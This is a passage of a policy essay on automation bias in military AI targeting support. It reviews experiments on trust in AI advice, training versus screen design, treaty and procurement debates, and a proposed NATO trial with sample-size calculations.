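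The doctors who received flawed suggestions scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that use of the AI was optional and that about 70% of the doctors used it.

Because the trial randomly assigned which doctors received the errors, the bad advice almost certainly caused the drop. But the trial had no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the course was useless or prevented a much larger drop. An army that wanted to know whether its AI course worked would need to give the same flawed advice to people who had taken the course and people who hadn't.

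### Does knowing more about AI help?

A little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and (in cities only) China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

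People with the least background in AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If a course has the same effect, an hour's introduction could lead a wary officer to trust AI too much.

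Training might keep people from relying too much on AI, but the study gave participants no course, so it did not test this. Familiarity and experience made up four-fifths of the "background" score, so it mostly measured exposure to AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz questions on AI correctly. The study is therefore better evidence about people who have used a few apps than about experts.

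In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI's advice was wrong and the correct answer was visible, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. Those figures are adjusted for sex, age, AI background and performance in practice rounds.

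The cadets also responded more sensibly than the public to information about testing. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Among the public, the two figures were almost identical. The cadets' response is encouraging because users should give more weight to advice from a well-tested system. The result also gives armies a reason to tell officers how much testing a system has had, instead of just warning them that AI makes mistakes.

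It is much less clear that West Point's training produced the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also better at the task unaided. In the practice rounds, they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but the adjustment may not fully remove its effect.

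AI background had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other differences, including whether someone was a cadet. So the cadets' greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain why they did better. They may have been more careful because of their military training in general, or because West Point selects careful people. Comparing West Point's first-years with its seniors, as Bell did, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

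Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates the rate of rejection, and therefore algorithm aversion. The number of rounds suggests that it includes ones in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer, so participants had no reason to switch.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest military experiment on automation bias found no sign of it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the Israeli law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a copy of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap (Shereshevsky, *The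 Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to a computer. But people can trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still trust it too much. To find out whether participants were too trusting, researchers would need to know how often participants approved wrong targets.

A reader raised a further puzzle in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. The paper itself mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved suggestions from an Israeli system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably mistaken, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer who distrusts the software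 may still approve its targets quickly if his commander has already decided it is accurate enough.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 trainee officers in Australia watched short films. In each film a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the trainee had to decide whether to fire a remote-controlled gun. Some films carried labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

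The trainees knew that the labels might be wrong, so a simple warning may have been enough to make them rely on their own eyes, which were not very reliable. In one set of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage, trainees made the right decision about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the stranger had a camera. They often shot someone who posed no threat, sometimes even when the label on the screen was correct.

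With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the labels. Even so, its result is a good reason not to count every rejection of a machine's advice as a success. If officers learn only that AI is fallible, they may ignore it when it correctly identifies someone as a journalist.

### Can a better screen do more than a course?

Explaining a system's recommendations can help when the advice is good, but it can also persuade people to accept bad advice. Many designers hope that explanations will make systems safer. In the Israeli experiment, explanations reduced soldiers' distrust and, according to the researchers, led them to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

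So an explanation is useful if an officer can quickly test it. "This vehicle matches the profile of a launcher" gives her nothing to check, but two photographs with times and locations let her see that the vehicle was parked outside a school that morning. Displaying the system's conclusion as well may undo some of the benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when the AI was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together did significantly worse than people with no help. When the researchers left out the verdict, there was no significant harm.

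A stricter method is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. For example, an officer might have to record her own judgement before the system reveals its recommendation, or write down one reason why the recommendation could be wrong. This has generally worked more reliably than explanations, but *AI Watchdog* describes a 373-person experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing methods all failed. People also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), so a busy headquarters might soon switch them off.

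The aircraft test at West Point included a form of cognitive forcing, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. Cadets might do worse than they did in the experiment if they used a real system that showed its recommendation first.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and blames problems such as opacity on design, not operators. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military has fielded a system, so certification should come before the contract. Patriot's displays and software support the first part of this argument. But the Army chose the default mode and the rote drills, and it could have changed both without buying a new system.

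No published experiment seems to have tested an AI course against a redesigned screen among serving officers. Research on other people supports making users judge for themselves before they see the system's answer more strongly than it supports an AI course. Armies can do both, and an officer who has to write down why the system may be wrong will write something more useful if she has learned how it usually fails.

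### Knowing, wanting and having time

Officers could fail to check a machine's advice because they don't know it can be wrong, don't want to question it, or can't check it quickly enough. A lecture mainly deals with the first problem. After 20 hours of lessons, the Pakistani doctors presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but this didn't prevent the drop in their scores.

In surveys, many American officers seem willing to question AI. West Point cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public was more likely to agree. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control, and was under international oversight. These answers suggest that officers already accept much of what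 AI norms require. But the surveys measured only attitudes, and among American soldiers in Iraq who took an ethics course, attitudes also changed more clearly than the most serious misconduct did.

Time pressure is probably the hardest problem. In an experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far AI advice moved their readings of tissue samples, on a scale where higher numbers mean more reliance. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The increase was modest, but war can put officers under much more pressure than a laboratory can, and for longer.

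Decision-support systems can also create time pressure. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 in a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in a ten-hour shift without a break would have 12 minutes for each. The doctors in Pakistan had about that long for each patient and could use their usual reference works, but the errors still misled them.

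Practice could make officers faster at checking AI recommendations and more willing to do it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) propose that military academies train officers to challenge these recommendations and to keep working without the system. They offer no test results, but the lost skills of the Patriot crews are a good reason to try it. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre could run exercises on Maven with planted errors. These would be most useful at the pace of a real operation, with instructors counting how many errors the officers catch. If trained officers catch most of the errors at 20 targets a day but few at 50, their commander will need either more officers or fewer targets.

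## How far does the comparison with law-of-war training hold?

The comparison holds best for an officer deciding whether to act on an AI system's recommendation. Like a soldier guarding a prisoner, she may know the rule and still break it because of her commander, her colleagues or a lack of time. The comparison holds less well for the people who build, buy and test the software, since few of them take a military course. Law-of-war norms and AI norms also differ in legal force, how long a lesson stays true and what happens to people who ignore them, though most of these differences are smaller in practice than in theory.

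### Who makes the decision?

Suppose targeting software marks a bakery's van as a rocket launcher, an officer approves the strike and three people die. The engineers had trained the software on pictures from a country where nobody drove vans of that shape. The testers had tried it only in clear weather, and the purchasing office had accepted their results because the contract required nothing more. The commander had told his staff to act quickly on any match the software scored above 80%, and the officer had five minutes to decide. Any of these people could have prevented the deaths, but probably only the officer and the commander would take a course on the limits of AI.

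Real cases were seldom as simple as the usual picture of law-of-war training, with one soldier, one rifle and one prisoner. Barker, Medina and the men who fired all contributed to the massacre at My Lai, and the aircrew at Kunduz depended on a headquarters that had given them a mission beyond their ability. Armies have therefore faced shared responsibility before, but it is new for civilians in a company to make some of the choices, perhaps years earlier and without knowing where anyone will use their product.

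The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) tried to deal with this. The Dutch foreign ministry launched it at the first REAIM summit, and its members include Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiments on automation bias. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and should record who is responsible for what from the first design until the system is scrapped. Otherwise, risks pass to the final users, who may have little ability to fix a flaw.

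According to GC REAIM, a state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces even if software influenced the decision. Commanders are accountable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The commission warns against extending that doctrine to treat machines as subordinates. Operators can commit war crimes, but a court must establish their state of mind. International law places no direct liability on companies.

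There might be nobody to convict in the case of the van, because the officer honestly believed she was attacking a launcher and the engineers never meant to hurt anyone. A law-of-war course prepares soldiers for choices that a court could later judge, but many of the choices behind a software error are too small or too far removed from the harm for a court to judge.

### Punishment on paper and in practice

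An officer commits no crime merely by ignoring an AI principle. If she also breaks the rule on precautions, the law of war applies as usual, but the declarations on AI add no penalty.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because courts have rarely punished violations of the law of war. Calley was the only man convicted of the killings at My Lai, and one corporal went to prison for a year over the treatment of Baha Mousa. Fear of a trial can't be the main reason most soldiers behave well.

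Armies could punish careless use of AI without waiting for a treaty. A soldier who fires his rifle by accident can face discipline even if the bullet hits nobody, and an army could treat approving a target without the required check the same way. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard wanted armies to punish minor offences for a similar reason. But officers might then hide their mistakes, so an army would need to punish people who skipped the check but protect those who did it, got it wrong and reported the error.

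### Lessons that expire

The rule against killing prisoners was the same in Vietnam and Afghanistan, so instructors could reuse the same lesson, but a lesson on how a particular AI model confuses vans with launchers may be wrong after the next update. GC REAIM recommends rechecking systems after significant updates, and more often if they learn while in use. It also recommends legal audits after a system enters service, because both the law and the system may have changed since the first review.

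Users could also lose permission to approve targets whenever the supplier changes the model, until they pass a short test on the new version. Hegseth's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of release could make these tests frequent, and a busy headquarters would probably not tolerate that. An army that takes the training seriously may therefore have to update its targeting software more slowly than its office software.

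General habits, such as asking where a report came from, last longer. But instructors need to check now and then that they still fit, since the Patriot crews' habits worked for missiles but failed with aircraft.

### Errors that look like successes

The strike on the van may leave only a report that the unit destroyed a launcher, whereas a massacre leaves bodies and witnesses. Australian patrols had to plant weapons to make a killing look lawful, but nobody has to fake evidence here, because the officer and everyone else who reads the report believe it. If nobody visits the site, the company might even use the picture of the van to train its next model to recognise launchers.

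Software can keep a much better record than a patrol does. GC REAIM recommends logging the model's configuration, its training data, software patches, outputs and the points at which people intervened. Investigators could then show the same recommendation to fifty other officers and see how many accept it, which they couldn't do with a firefight because it can't be repeated.

In this respect, researchers should find AI norms easier to study than the law of war. Still, a log may show that an officer approved a target after 40 seconds but not whether she looked at the photograph, and it can't show who was in the van. So someone has to collect reports from the ground, which was part of the work the Pentagon reduced in 2025.

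### Shared practice or binding rules?

At the November 2026 review conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist. The American position leaves room for new norms that aren't legally binding, but Russia's suggests that there is little need for new norms of any kind.

There is a reasonable case for developing shared practice before a binding treaty. Armies are still discovering how these systems fail, and a rule written too early could ban something harmless while missing something dangerous. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the main developers. Voluntary rules have sometimes come before binding ones. For example, the Oxford Manual of 1880 was only advice, and governments agreed on binding rules for land warfare at The Hague in 1899.

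Software changes a lot in nineteen years, though, and governments that ask for patience may mostly want to avoid restrictions. The Associated Press reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. Shared practice hasn't spread steadily either, since fewer governments have endorsed the latest REAIM declaration than endorsed either of the first two.

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the ICRC and the United Nations want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that target people.

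The argument about unpredictable weapons is hard to answer by promising better training. A course can teach officers which mistakes a system tends to make, but not how to foresee mistakes that nobody can predict. A ban can prevent those mistakes by keeping the weapon out of use.

The ICRC also thinks that voluntary rules are not enough. After nearly ten years of talks, governments had produced non-binding prohibitions and limits, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) called for more specific and practical rules. In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC repeated their appeal for a treaty, warning that "the risks have intensified" in a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

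Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting treaty negotiations at the November conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold supports a treaty and writes as a disappointed advocate, but the other reports agree on how the night ended.

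A group of experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. But any of the convention's 128 parties can still block a binding text. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the convention, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did.

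Those two treaties offer some evidence for both sides. They gave small allies a stronger legal reason to object than a declaration would have when a larger partner wanted to use the weapons. But they also lost members, or accommodated the United States, when governments felt they needed the weapons.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might change little for officers who use decision-support software. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force without human intervention, while a system like Maven sends its recommendations to a person. Even if campaigners won everything they asked for in Geneva, an officer could still have five minutes to make a decision about a van that the software had scored.

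### Putting the rules into contracts

A third group would put more of the effort into design and purchasing. *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief, argues that armed forces should be able to show why they are right to rely on a system. They would need testable properties, enforceable processes and people who answer for the result. The brief admits that governments have no ready-made model to adopt.

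GC REAIM wants governments to use purchasing rules and contracts to make companies show early on how they have reduced the risks. For example, a contract could require tests in fog, or a screen that shows the evidence before the score. The contract binds the supplier, the buyer can refuse to pay, and only two parties have to agree to it instead of 128.

Setting norms through contracts works only if the buyer cares about them. Hegseth's strategy lets a board waive many of the Pentagon's own requirements, and NATO bought Maven without considering another supplier, which probably made it harder to demand changes. Even with a good contract, training is still necessary, because someone has to use the system and notice when the fog is worse than anything in the tests.

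The commission doesn't belong wholly to any of these camps. It wants a legally binding commitment to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control, and a binding agreement on military AI incidents. Its precedent for the second is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. For most other uses, it offers governments either voluntary rules with a way of checking progress or a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details for later.

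Better contracts would probably be the fastest way to help officers who use targeting software. A treaty matters more for weapons that nobody can predict, and for stopping a new defence minister from dropping a predecessor's requirements.

### Can an ethics code change what developers do?

If engineers make some of the important choices, teaching them norms may make sense too. Companies and professional societies have written ethics codes for this purpose, but a 2018 experiment gives little reason to think that reading a code is enough.

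In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned participants to read either that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards or that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text.

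Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. Most came from questions that developers had posted online. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

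The experiment was too small to prove that codes are useless. On a single dilemma, the comparison between the two groups of professionals has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so a code that changed one answer in ten could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison group had also read about "strong ethical standards", so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and others found no effect.

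A few minutes with a code is also a very weak form of teaching, closer to the pocket cards that American soldiers received on arrival in Vietnam than to four years at West Point. A profession that could expel people for breaking its code might get a different result.

More promisingly, McNamara and colleagues found by accident that students who said they recognised the Volkswagen story were less likely to have agreed to write the cheating software. None of the 19 who mentioned it after the dilemmas had agreed, compared with 12 of the other 44. The comparison wasn't randomised, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Still, the result fits with what soldiers in Australia and the Philippines preferred, which was lessons about dilemmas that an instructor had really faced. Engineers who build targeting software might learn more from an afternoon studying how a Patriot battery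 shot down a Tornado jet than from reading more principles.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with developers of military software. A company could do so cheaply by giving half of its new engineers a code and the other half a case study, then comparing the results.

### Officer training

If AI courses follow the pattern of law-of-war courses, they will change officers' knowledge and stated views more reliably than their conduct. A slides-only course will probably achieve little. A course in which commanders discuss real errors with their own officers may do better, judging by the short ethics course in Iraq. Some of the benefit will fade within months, as it did among the Swiss officers.

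Other changes have to accompany the course. The most important is giving officers enough time to use what they learned, such as checking three sources. GC REAIM recommends that standard procedures match the training, so that officers use the same method in headquarters that they learned at school. It also suggests borrowing the idea of human readiness levels, which would grade how ready people are to use a technology, much as engineers already grade how ready the technology is. A commander could then refuse to switch on even a system that works perfectly if only a third of the staff had shown they could handle it.

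The course could fail without anyone noticing if an army tracks only attendance. It could also make officers too trusting of the software or too suspicious of it. An officer with excellent judgement may move to another post after two years, just as the software's next version arrives.

### Doctrine

Written guidance has changed conduct when commanders turned it into orders and made it clear that they cared. The best example is NATO's tactical directive in Afghanistan. It covered a specific act, bombing houses, and headquarters could see whether troops obeyed. A sentence in a doctrine manual about "appropriate" human judgement names no specific act, and headquarters can't see whether troops follow it.

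Doctrine on AI would therefore work better if it led to orders that someone can check. For example, an order could forbid staff to send a target forward until they have confirmed it with at least one source that the software did not use. GC REAIM wants armed forces to revise their rules of engagement and procedures to specify a system's intended and unintended uses. After an unexpected result, they should find out whether staff followed the procedures and reconsider whether to keep using the system.

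The guidance also needs to specify which aim comes first when two conflict. An officer ordered to be both fast and thorough will probably be fast, because her commander can see the queue of targets but not her checks. Liberian soldiers had a similar difficulty when they were trained both to obey the president and to protect the people. A usable order might put thorough checks ahead of speed unless friendly troops are under fire.

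Doctrine can fail when people repeat its wording without following it. Australian patrols learned which phrases satisfied headquarters, and targeting staff could also learn to type "confirmed by second source" without having one. To catch this, supervisors would have to check the sources behind a random sample of approvals. New leaders can also cancel doctrine as quickly as their predecessors wrote it, although officers who learned it may keep some of the habits it taught them.

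### Interoperability requirements

If NATO agrees on a training standard for AI, members will probably teach it as unevenly as they teach the law of war, because a poorly trained officer is much harder to notice than a faulty data label.

With a shared network, NATO could enforce training in a way that was never possible for the law of war. It could give targeting permissions on Maven only to people who have passed a test on the current version. A government might ignore a training standard for years, but it would notice at once if its officers couldn't log in to the part of the system they needed. NATO could also certify a unit only if its staff catch enough planted errors in exercises.

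Allies would first have to agree on what their terms for military AI mean. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common vocabulary across services, agencies and countries. For example, if a Dutch officer takes "verified" to mean that a person has looked at the picture, and an American colleague uses it for two matching sensors, a target can pass between them without anyone having looked at the picture. GC REAIM proposes a shared collection of definitions and good practice, and a scheme in which armed forces assess themselves and then review one another.

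This channel could fail if the largest partner's influence weakens the standards of its allies. Canada weakened its own law on cluster munitions so that its officers could serve under American command, and allies that depend on American software may lower their AI standards to keep working with American forces. A strict test could also exclude the armies that most need help, unless richer allies pay for the teaching. A common test would also spread any mistake to every member. For example, if the examiners don't know that the software confuses vans with launchers, officers could pass without knowing it.

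### A trial for targeting staff

NATO could fairly easily test whether a course on AI's limits makes targeting staff less likely to follow bad advice, because its members already train on the same software.

Suppose NATO offers a two-day course on how the system fails, with practice in checking its recommendations. Organisers draw lots to decide which teams take the course now and which take it six months later. Meanwhile, the second group gets two days of ordinary practice with the software, so that extra time using it can't explain the result. The organisers draw lots for whole teams rather than individuals because people who have taken the course will talk to their teammates.

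Both groups then work through the same invented operation, in which most of the recommendations are correct and a few are faulty. The main measure is how often people accept the faulty ones. The organisers should publish this measure before they begin, so that they can't pick a more flattering one afterwards.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose staff accept faulty advice 40% of the time without the course and 30% with it. (Both rates are invented.) The organisers want 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size if it is real. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the course does nothing. If each person judges one faulty recommendation, the number of people in each group is roughly:

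(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect. Because of that square, a trial of a course that reduced the rate only to 35% would need about four times as many people.

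People in the same team tend to behave alike, so ten colleagues provide less information than ten strangers. Statisticians measure this with an intra-team correlation, which is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always give the same answer. For teams of ten with a correlation of 0.05, the organisers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. This raises it to about 512 people in each group, which takes 52 teams per group, or 104 in all.

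| Design, using the invented rates of 40% and 30% | People per group | Teams of ten per group |
|---|---|---|
| Lots drawn for individuals | 353 | None |
| Lots drawn for teams, correlation 0.05 | 512 | 52 |
| Lots drawn for teams, correlation 0.10 | 671 | 68 |
| Correlation 0.05, five faulty recommendations per person | 314 | 32 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two answers from the same person. Giving everyone several faulty recommendations makes the trial much smaller, but each person then needs more time. If one recommendation in twenty is faulty, as it might be with a fairly good system, a person has to judge 100 to meet five faulty ones, which takes 20 hours at 12 minutes each. Organisers could save time by making every fifth recommendation faulty, but staff would soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

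NATO could run even the larger version. It needs 1,040 people, and NATO's version of Maven has more than 10,000 users. The organisers could spread it over a year of exercises, as long as each exercise included teams from both groups.

They should also count how often people reject correct advice. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are faulty, cutting the acceptance of faulty advice from 40% to 30% would stop five more mistakes. But if the course also raised the rejection of correct advice from 10% to 15%, staff would turn down about 48 more genuine targets. A commander would need both figures to judge whether the course had helped.

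The organisers could also use the same 104 teams to test a redesigned screen. Half the teams in each group would use a version that hides the software's verdict until they have recorded their own. This would need no extra teams as long as the course's effect doesn't depend strongly on which screen a team uses, and the results would help armies decide whether to spend money on the course or on redesigning the screen. Each team should also do part of the exercise at 20 targets a day and part at 50, to show whether the course still helps under time pressure.

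People in both groups will probably be more careful than usual if they know they are in a trial. The organisers could partly correct for this by checking the logs of later exercises, when nobody is thinking about the trial, and comparing the teams again before the second group takes its course. They could also follow the same teams into real operations if commanders agreed to plant no errors there and to investigate a random sample of approved targets afterwards.
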